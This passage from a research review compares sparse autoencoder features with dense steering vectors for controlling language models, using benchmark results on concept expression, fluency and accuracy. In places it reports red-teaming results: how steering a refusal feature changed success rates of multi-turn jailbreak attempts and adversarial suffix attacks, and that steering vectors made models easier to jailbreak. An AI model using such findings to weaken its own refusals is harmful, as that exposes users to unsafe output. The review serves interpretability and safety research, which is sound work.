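Feedback from the output can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised steering vector has that too and came last in AxBench. The supervised vector has no detector, however. Having to detect the concept as well probably keeps w close to a direction that the model already uses for it, and stops gradient descent from finding one that only raises the probability of 72 particular responses. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this account, although their supervised vector brought in slightly more of the concept than ReFT-r1 did. It also did about 70% more damage to instruction following and fluency, so if the detector made the difference, it helped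 by limiting side effects. But the two methods ran at different strengths, so part of the extra damage may come from stronger steering.

Training on examples of the target concept accounts for only a minor part of ReFT-r1's lead over features chosen by their labels, which need no examples. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 vectors for some 16,000 concepts, then trained a language model to predict a concept's vector from its description, and tested it on 500 concepts it hadn't seen. For those concepts, the generated vectors used the same information as a feature chosen by label, a short description and no example texts. They scored 0.415 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.466 on Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 20, against 0.151 and 0.191 for features. Vectors trained directly on examples scored 0.509 and 0.630. However, the model that generated the vectors did learn from a very large number of examples of other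 concepts.

Vectors also transferred between models. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on the larger model, passed its vectors through one linear map, and used them to steer the smaller model, scoring 0.444 at layer 20. It seems unlikely that a vector would transfer so well if it depended on a quirk of one network.

### Other head-to-head tests

Bhalla and colleagues used an easier test than AxBench and reached a similar ranking. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as the opening of a haiku or a request for a favourite joke, that a model could plausibly continue on almost any topic, whereas the concepts in AxBench may not fit the instructions. They meant the results as a kind of upper bound. On four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, they measured how often the output showed the intended topic and how coherent it remained, based on grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

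One study tested directions from the logit lens alongside SAE features, probes and steering vectors. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each "feature" is then one token's score. To steer, the experimenter raises the score of a token such as "coffee" and maps the result back into an activation. The logit lens and a trained variant of it beat both SAE features and probes on simple, concrete topics. Prompting preserved coherence better than any of these methods.

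The success of the logit lens is weak evidence about abstract concepts, since raising a token's score is a very direct way to get a topic that one word can name. But it shows that a sparse dictionary wasn't necessary for the easiest cases. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results of SAE features to wrong labels, and those of probes and steering vectors to accidental correlations in the training data. The second explanation agrees with the purity argument about dense vectors. The coherence comparison is less informative for features, because some of their loss of coherence may come from reconstruction error that wasn't added back.

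The best recent result for a sparse method comes from *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). The targets were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The method doesn't add the decoder direction of one chosen feature. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the sparse features of a middle layer's attention queries, the vectors with which a token looks up information from other tokens. The study compares this with the same kind of optimisation on dense activations and with contrastive activation addition, a mean-difference method. On AxBench's scoring, the sparse method came first on five of the six levels:

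| Target level | Sparse, optimised | Dense, optimised | Mean-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.752 |
| Create | 0.764 | 0.697 | – |
| Evaluate | 1.399 | 1.389 | – |

This comparison is fairer than most because both the sparse and dense methods are optimised. The sparse version then scores 0.01 to 0.07 points higher on these levels, though on "understand" switching from averaging to optimising raised the score more than switching from dense to sparse. On the higher levels, the gain came from stronger expression of the target, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. The sparse method therefore had more effect with similar side effects, which is evidence of better targeting. These results apply only to optimised combinations of features, so they don't change AxBench's findings on steering with raw features.

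*From Weights to Activations*, a position paper by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), reviews the literature and rates families of methods on eight criteria. It gives difference-based, optimised and dictionary-based steering the same positive rating for specificity, which means changing the target with little spillover into other behaviour. The scale has only three grades and the paper adds no measurements, but the reviewers evidently did not find that published work showed dictionary methods to be more specific. They rated dictionary methods lower than the other two for reliability.

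### What tilts the result

Several choices in AxBench favour SAE features, especially the use of SAE labels as concepts. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) raises a different objection to a fixed concept list. Methods that discover their own features will find different ones, so a list taken from one dictionary can't be used for another. The paper instead takes concepts from each method's own features and builds mean-difference vectors for those same concepts.

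Choosing the strength separately for each concept probably helps features too. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that tuning the strength for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to it. Yang and colleagues used one strength per method for the table above, which may be part of why it does not include features.

The mean-difference vectors in AxBench may also be weaker than they need to be. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the text and token positions they took activations from. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. Averaged over three models and several ways of building the vector, the success rate was 0.476 when the activations came from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour. It was 0.198, the lowest of six options,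 when they were averaged over all the tokens of answers that already showed the behaviour.

AxBench's method is close to that last one. Ye and colleagues suggest that the useful signal is strongest just before the model produces the behaviour, and that activations taken afterwards mostly reflect what the text already contains. Their averages include both SAE-feature vectors and mean-difference vectors, so we can't use them to scale up the 0.239. But a better choice of activations would probably widen the gap between mean-difference vectors and features chosen by label, which don't depend on source texts.

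The training texts have another flaw, which affects only the methods that learn from them. The instructions for writing them, which Yang and colleagues reprint, called for a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A vector trained to make such texts more likely may learn some of the incoherence along with the concept.

Other choices may favour dense vectors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and later judged whether the steered output showed it, so vectors trained on those texts could match that model's version of the concept more closely than features, which weren't trained on them. This can't explain much of the result, though, because Yang and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write the texts, and ReFT-r1 still scored higher than mean-difference vectors, with features below both. Wu and colleagues scaled each feature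 by a maximum activation taken from a public database, which could also have put features at a disadvantage, but the average for features fell from 0.165 to 0.152 when they recomputed the maximum from their own data, as they did for the other methods.

Many of AxBench's labels describe single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a function word. Some of these are bad targets for any method. For example, a model steered successfully towards commas produces text that looks broken. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left such concepts out of a study with human raters for this reason. These labels lower all the scores and make successful steering look like a side effect, but every method in AxBench was tested on the same labels, so they can't by themselves explain why features score below ReFT-r1.

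The other problem is wrong labels, which affect only the features. AxBench's detection test suggests that such labels are common. The test measures how reliably a method gives a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mean-difference vectors scored 0.942 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.938, but features chosen by label scored 0.695. Many features were evidently not very active on texts written to match their labels.

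Choosing features that detect the concept better did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues tested this with SAE-A, a variant that uses the training examples to choose features. This raised the detection rank from ninth to fifth out of twelve methods, just behind prompting, but SAE-A steered slightly worse than the features chosen by label. Labels that point to poor detectors therefore aren't the only reason for the low steering score, since a feature can detect a concept well and still do little to produce it.

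*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports nearly three times the original AxBench score after filtering features by their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen, who took their labels from human tags, scored close to a fine-tuning baseline but below prompting.

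## How much does amplifying a feature harm fluency and unrelated abilities?

Most features in AxBench add too little of the concept to the model's output for their scores to show how much harm a successful feature would do. Other studies amplified features that do produce the intended behaviour, then tested the model's coherence, knowledge or mathematics. The losses range from almost nothing to near-total collapse and depend heavily on steering strength.

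### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues looked for an SAE feature that would make Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests when amplified. The SAE was trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They asked the model for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and kept the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

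The table shows the results for this feature, a second refusal feature from the same search, and two other methods. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
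| Second feature at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |

The main feature clearly works, including in conversations of up to ten turns in which another model tried to coax out harmful content. The attacker's average success rate in those conversations fell from 56% to 43% at a clamp of 10 and to 33% at 12. But the last increase in strength, from 10 to 12, does much more harm than good. It raises refusals of harmful requests by 5 points and refusals of harmless ones by 28, and it lowers scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K.

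The main feature also didn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was 52 points without steering, 50 at a clamp of 10 and 28 at 12. The second feature widened the gap to 60 points, but it still lowered the MMLU score by 11 points. Choosing a feature only by how much it raises refusals of harmful requests favours one that makes the model refuse everything.

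Attention steering makes some of the model's attention heads give more weight to a highlighted passage, here the safety prompt. It raised refusals of harmful prompts about as much as the main feature did at 10, with similar losses on both benchmarks but more refusals of harmless prompts. So the feature did slightly less damage than attention steering for a similar effect. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not test a mean-difference vector, so their results don't show whether a dense vector would have done less damage than the feature.

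### Why accuracy falls when the model isn't refusing

O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model's lower benchmark scores came from wrong answers. They also looked for refusals, which would have been the simplest explanation, and found none. One problem asked how many flats were empty in a building with 15 floors and 8 flats per floor, if three quarters of the flats were occupied. The steered model answered 270, but the correct answer is 30.

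On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Always answering C would score about 25%, so this bias could account for much of the fall to 36%. It can't explain the fall on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. Among MMLU subjects, world history fell furthest, from 81% to 27%, but accuracy also fell in harmless subjects that are unlikely to prompt a refusal, such as mathematics.

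The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the harm either. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering, it scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to the original model. They also added the reconstruction error back in when they steered.

To check whether refusal was a special case, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy that had been active in the same Molotov cocktail refusal. In some tests, this reduced benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature, so the losses don't seem to come from a conflict between safety and ability. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model credited the characters to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", but it answered a question about the location of the United Nations headquarters normally.

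Another possibility is that the refusal feature is already slightly active on harmless questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by multiplying the feature's existing value instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 barely changed the MMLU score, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to 1.8%. They concluded that the feature is present in harmless benchmark text. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they describe the multiplied value as a pre-activation, the encoder's output before the SAE discards all but the 32 largest values. Multiplying by 500 could therefore turn a negligible value, which the SAE would normally discard, into a large one. The score is also far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

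O'Brien and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but their results count against the idea that a feature with a narrow label will have narrow effects, at least at these strengths.

### How quickly the damage grows

The same researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a wider range of strengths. These are the results for the better of two refusal features:

| Clamp value | Refusals of harmful prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
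|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

Raising the clamp to 2 increases refusals of harmful prompts by 17 points and lowers scores by 5 points on MMLU and 2 on GSM8K. Between 2.5 and 3, the GSM8K score collapses, while refusals rise by only 2 points. Testing this feature only at a clamp of 2 would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about its safety from testing it only at 3. The MMLU score falls much more gradually than the GSM8K score, probably because picking a letter takes fewer steps than working through a problem, so an error has less chance to spread.

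Mild steering also did little harm to Phi-3 Mini's unrelated abilities. Clamping both refusal features to 4 lowered its MMLU score by 3 points and raised its GSM8K score by 2. It also cut the success rate from 54% to 13% for one type of automated attack, which adds a string of characters to the request. The researchers had optimised those strings against the unsteered model, which probably made them easier to disrupt.

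Small gains like these may not be noise. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved measures unrelated to the target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. If any small disturbance could produce the gains, the reversed vector should have produced them too.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions.

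All 29 features had roughly the same safe range, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that the loss of ability at high strength depends more on the size of the edit than on the concept the feature represents. The accuracy figures are noisy, though, because they come from ten sampled answers per question, so the study could have missed small losses inside the range.

### Side effects within the safe range

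A feature can leave general knowledge intact and still affect behavior unrelated to its label. Anthropic also measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test, and answers to multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. One of the features in this study was the gender bias awareness feature, described earlier as a problem for the purity argument. Moving it from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, so it affected age bias more than gender bias, the subject of its label.

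A feature for anti-abortion views shows the same problem. Over the same range, it raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it did not appear to be active on text about immigration. A feature for immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Someone choosing a feature for immigration by its label would have picked the one with the smaller effect, and would not have expected the abortion feature to affect those answers.

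Some of this spillover may come from real associations between opinions rather than from a flaw in the feature. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports similar effects from four prompts, two that gave the model a general view for or against abortion rights and two that gave it a strong view.

| Method | Difference in anti-abortion answers | Difference in anti-immigration answers |
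|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | 50 points | 22 points |
| General prompts, for and against | 70 points | 35 points |
| Strong prompts, for and against | 55 points | 8 points |

The strong prompts came closest to matching the feature's intended effect, and they changed immigration answers about a third as much as the feature did. The general prompts had proportionally slightly more spillover than the feature. These results show that the feature wasn't unusually precise, but two prompts in each pair are too few to show that prompting is more targeted.

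Broad effects can also be desirable. Raising the strength of a feature for considering multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. Amplifying a feature for neutrality reduced all nine kinds of bias but slightly lowered accuracy. The researchers wanted these changes, but neither result is evidence of precision, because each feature changed many things at once.

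Anthropic's researchers did not compare features with dense vectors. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, and they acknowledge that this may have added unintended effects.

### Repetition, and steering that fades

As steering strength rises, the model's text tends to drift off topic before it becomes incoherent. Durmus and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering with the gender bias feature. Without steering, Claude offered completions with "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about men in elementary teaching, in less polished English.

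Stronger steering often makes a model repeat one word. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), Xie steered Google's Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step mathematical reasoning. Adding a feature at a constant strength of 600 made the smaller model write "Since Since Since". At a strength of 200, the model kept some of its accuracy.

One likely reason for the repetition is that a transformer's layers rescale the residual stream before using it. If the added vector is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled result is nearly the same at every position, regardless of the text. The model then has little information about what it has just written and keeps predicting the same word. This could happen with any long enough vector, whether it is a sparse-autoencoder feature or a dense steering vector.

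Xie's remedy is to start strongly and then let the steering fade. At generation step t, counting from 0, the strength is

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where ω and k control how fast it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first step, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3.2 at the ninth. Almost all of the steering therefore happens in the first few words. Fast decay worked better than slow decay, with the best results at k = 3 or 4.

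With this schedule, Xie compared single features with mean-difference vectors on four sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the feature raised the smaller model's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%, against 13.0% for the mean-difference vector. On the larger model, the mean-difference vector did better on GSM8K but did harm on SVAMP, a set of simpler problems:

| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
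| Unsteered | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Mean-difference vector | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Starting the answer with "First" | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| SAE feature | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| Starting the answer with "to" | 51.6% | 68.3% |

On SVAMP, the mean-difference vector and the feature differ mainly in which opening they make the model produce. The mean-difference vector worked by making the model begin with "First", and supplying that word without any steering lowered accuracy almost as much. The feature avoided this drop, and its results were close to those from supplying the word "to". The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether either vector damages the model's ability to reason.

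The results on formatting were also mixed. Without an instruction in the prompt, the mean-difference vector produced valid JSON, a structured data format, 97.6% of the time, while the best single feature did so 43.9% of the time. The feature did better on writing in capitals (81.6% to 65.5%), and the two were close on lower case. These scores all measure the intended behaviour, and Xie didn't test what else changed.

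Fading also suits some aims better than others. A few words are enough to start a model reasoning step by step, but a format has to last for the whole answer, and Xie kept the strength constant for formatting tasks. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds an SAE direction at only some token positions, chosen at random. It reports better fluency for the same shift in behaviour, because more activations stay close to what the model normally produces. The comparison is properly matched, but it is between two ways of applying a feature, not between a feature and a dense vector.

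### Goodfire's Auto Steer

Users can let a tool choose the features and strengths. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a short description such as "be funny" and generates examples with and without that behaviour. It finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, optimises a value for each feature and applies them together.

*Mind the Coherence Gap* describes a small test from January 2025, with ten behaviours and 30 prompts for each. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale and produced less of the requested behaviour than prompting did. When asked for a creative story about a magical forest, the steered model produced words about creativity instead of a creative story, writing "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

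The fuller test in *Mind the Performance Gap* used 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, and asked the models to reason before answering:

| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
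| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

This time Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than prompting, but average accuracy fell sharply. The drop varied widely between behaviours. On the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8% when steering towards being concise, but only 24.7% when steering towards being educational. Academic questions already call for concise or analytical answers, so there was less to change for those behaviours.

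Some of the lost accuracy comes from missing answer tags, because the researchers marked any response without the required tag as wrong. Coherence and accuracy were also less closely correlated than the averages suggest. The correlation across individual responses was about 0.30, so coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether an answer was right. A user who checked only that the steered text read well would miss many of the errors.

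The study tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. Llama's mathematical ability failed abruptly in the refusal experiment, so a slightly lower setting might have done much less harm here. Auto Steer also combines several features and optimises their values, so the results don't isolate the effect of a single decoder direction. The study compared Auto Steer only with prompting.

### What dense vectors cost

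Several studies report much smaller losses for dense vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work in which mean-difference vectors lowered MMLU scores by a couple of points at strengths of 1 and −1, though text quality fell at larger strengths. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5% across models, behaviours and strengths, but the vectors made the models easier to jailbreak. Anthropic's features, within their safe range, also left knowledge largely intact while having an unwanted effect elsewhere.

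Steering can also leave fluency largely intact. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering a model towards particular values lowered its average fluency rating from 4.16 to 3.98 and raised average perplexity from 2.27 to 2.48.

Comparing these figures with the 10-point and 33-point falls in MMLU from Phi-3 Mini's main refusal feature doesn't show that dense vectors are safer, because the studies used different models, behaviours and strengths. Features also did little harm at low strength. MMLU may also be the wrong test. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses GSM8K as its main measure of ability and treats MMLU as "dose-blind", meaning that its score doesn't track steering strength. O'Brien and colleagues did see MMLU fall as strength rose, but Llama still scored above 50% on it when it scored 7% on GSM8K.

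Dense vectors can certainly do severe damage. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabrication at layers 19 to 32 and measured its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text. The result depended on where the vectors came from:

| Source of the vector | Perplexity at −0.5 | Perplexity at −1 | Perplexity at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 5.2–5.5 | 7.3–8.1 | 13.9–14.6 |
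| Tokens of the response | 7.6–8.0 | 44–48 | 276–401 |

The vectors taken from responses damaged fluency more and steered less effectively. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that the most useful signal comes just before the model starts to answer. Random vectors left perplexity near its normal level, so steering strength alone doesn't explain the damage. The model was far more sensitive to some directions than to others, and careless averaging produced one to which it was very sensitive.

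The harm also depends on how the experimenter applies the vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty kept MMLU within about 3 points of its unsteered score, while another, which wrongly corrected harmless inputs, lost 16 points. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. Accuracy held up at most angles but dropped on every benchmark over one range, and smaller models were more susceptible. The paper attributes the drop to other features that lie in the same plane, which the rotation also affects.

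A few studies come closer to a direct comparison. In *YaPO* (2026), steering towards the norms of different cultures left MMLU scores near their unsteered level, whether the vectors were dense or learned in an SAE's sparse space. This is some evidence against a large difference in side effects, but the sparse vectors were trained rather than being raw SAE features, and MMLU may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference.

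*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used SAE features to make gpt-oss-20b hedge, check itself and consider alternatives, raising their strength as far as possible while the text stayed coherent. At that strength, a single feature had a substantial effect on 10 of 33 prompts and a combination of five features on 16, compared with 23 for the paper's own method, which steers using clusters in the model's representations. The test was small, and it compared the features with this method rather than with a mean-difference vector.

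None of these studies steers the same model with a raw feature and a mean-difference vector, matches the two on the intended behaviour, and then compares how much ability the model loses. Yang and colleagues designed their evaluation to allow such comparisons, but the features they tested were too weak to appear in their detailed results. Phi-3 Mini would be a good model to start with because its refusal feature is strong. An experimenter could adjust a mean-difference vector until the model refused 91% of the harmful Wild Guard prompts, then check whether it refused fewer than 41% of the harmless ones and scored above 58.6% on MMLU and 70.0% on GSM8K.

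## Do better-chosen features close the gap?

AxBench paired each SAE feature with the concept in its label, which came from text that activates the feature. Features that detect a concept but can't produce it therefore lowered the average score for feature steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed a quick test for finding features that do produce their concept, and reported scores on Gemma-2-9B about three times as high as the original scores after applying it. Selection makes feature steering more effective, but much of that threefold increase has other causes, and few studies of selection measure side effects separately.

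### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues find the tokens that a feature points to by multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output matrix, as in the logit lens, and keeping the 20 tokens with the highest scores. If those tokens also activate the feature, it is an input feature. If amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce them, it is an output feature. A feature can be both or neither.

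For the input score, the researchers take 20 to 100 passages on which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each passage where its activation peaks. If T is the set of peak tokens and L is the list of 20, then

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once as usual and once with the feature strongly amplified. In each run, let p be the probability of the most likely next token in L, r its rank among all tokens, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

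P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

The token's rank hardly affects the output score, because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. An output score of 0.1 therefore means that amplifying the feature gives one of its own tokens about a 10% chance of coming next. Calculating the score takes around six seconds per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

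Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few individual features scored high on both.

One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At low and medium strengths it had no visible effect. At high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, apparently because the feature made it act as if it had just read "primary". A feature at layer 22 pointed to forms of the word "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At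 high strength it only repeated "hair".

The pattern across layers makes sense because few layers remain near the end of the network to transform an added direction, so adding the direction for "hair" raises that token's score almost directly. Steering with a late output feature is therefore similar to steering with the logit lens, which doesn't need an SAE and beat SAE features on simple topics in tests by Bhalla and colleagues.

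To check that the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues gave the models 50 neutral openings and counted how often tokens from L appeared in the next 20 tokens. They appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 times among features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no improvement, and the filter also helped within the later layers, so it does more than pick out late features. But this test is partly circular, because the output score measures how likely the model is to produce those same tokens. AxBench is a better test, since a judge checks the text for the concept named in the feature's label.

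### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Arad and colleagues took AxBench's 500 concept-feature pairs at each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B and dropped the features whose output score fell below a threshold. The table compares their results with the original AxBench scores. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
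|---|---|---|
| Features, original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench score | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Even before filtering, the features scored higher than they did in AxBench. At layer 31, the new setup added 0.247 points and the filter added 0.083, so the filter accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement there. At layer 20, the setup added 0.102 and the filter added 0.253. The filter alone raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, much less than the threefold total gain over the published figures.

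Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and matched the instructions to the type of concept, pairing a mathematical concept with a mathematics problem, for example. This matching probably made it easier to mention the concept while staying on topic.

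They also averaged the three ratings over a concept's test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method and can give a much higher one. For example, a feature that leaves four of five responses unchanged and turns the fifth into fluent but off-topic text about the concept would score 0.83 instead of 0.

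Filtered and unfiltered features can validly be compared because the same judge scored both in the same way, but neither can be validly compared with dense vectors, whose scores Arad and colleagues copied from AxBench. At layer 31, unfiltered features scored 0.387, almost as high as ReFT-r1's 0.401. When both went through the original AxBench procedure, ReFT-r1 scored nearly three times as high as features. The filtered features' lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore not good evidence that they steer better. At layer 20, the paper reports that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score, and the ratio to ReFT-r1's is 87%.

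Filtering also changes which concepts go into the average. Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept. If 30% of the features at layer 20 passed the strictest filter, the other 70% would average only 0.185, since the features that passed average 0.546 and all the features average 0.293. A user who wanted one of the dropped concepts would learn that its feature probably won't work, but would have no better feature to use.

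The surviving concepts are probably easier for other methods too. A feature can get a high output score only by promoting particular tokens, which favours concepts that a single word can express. The averages for ReFT-r1 and mean-difference vectors still include all 500 concepts. A fair test would score the dense vectors on the surviving concepts with the same judge. Alternatively, an experimenter could collect several candidate features for every concept and steer with the one that has the highest output score, so that no concept drops out.

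### Features labelled from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as selecting the features. People who post on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They compared the predictions with the real tags using a calibrated F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses:

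F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts correctly predicted to have the tag, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of misses, and π the share of posts with the tag. The weight on false alarms, w, is 1 in the ordinary F1 score. That score depends on how common the tag is, so scores for different tags are hard to compare. The calibrated version scores each tag as if it appeared on a fixed share π₀ of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so for a tag on 5% of posts, w is about 53 and one false alarm counts as much as 53 misses. This favours features that are active on a large share of a post's tokens when the tag's topic dominates the post, but not otherwise.

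The study dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma-2-9B, the features for several of the 11 forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than prompting.

Unlike Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen reproduced the original result. One hundred random features with their original labels scored about as low as in AxBench, so the new setup alone doesn't seem to have raised the scores. Choosing the strength separately for each feature can't explain the gain either, since AxBench did the same. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, but they presumably tuned the random features the same way, and those still scored low.

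Simpler concepts explain part of the gain. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's labels, probably because "baseball" is a clearer concept than "error messages related to system calls and file operations". LoRA and dense vectors would probably score higher on the tags too. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features' score on the tags with LoRA's published score on AxBench's labels, so the similar scores don't show that features steer as well as LoRA on the same concepts.

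But the features themselves were also better. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected still steered better than random ones when given their original labels back. This was true even without the output score, which added only a modest improvement. Choosing features by how well they detect a concept didn't help at all in AxBench, but AxBench had to find a feature for every one of its 500 concepts, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches. Good detection may help to find concepts that an SAE has learned well without helping much with a concept chosen in advance.

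The method also worked at layer 17, which the researchers hadn't used to develop it, but they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different family of SAEs.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each feature from passages that activated it, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages would also activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's procedure, on 100 features per SAE.

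SAEs with more interpretable features steered slightly better. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active at a time, and absent or slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

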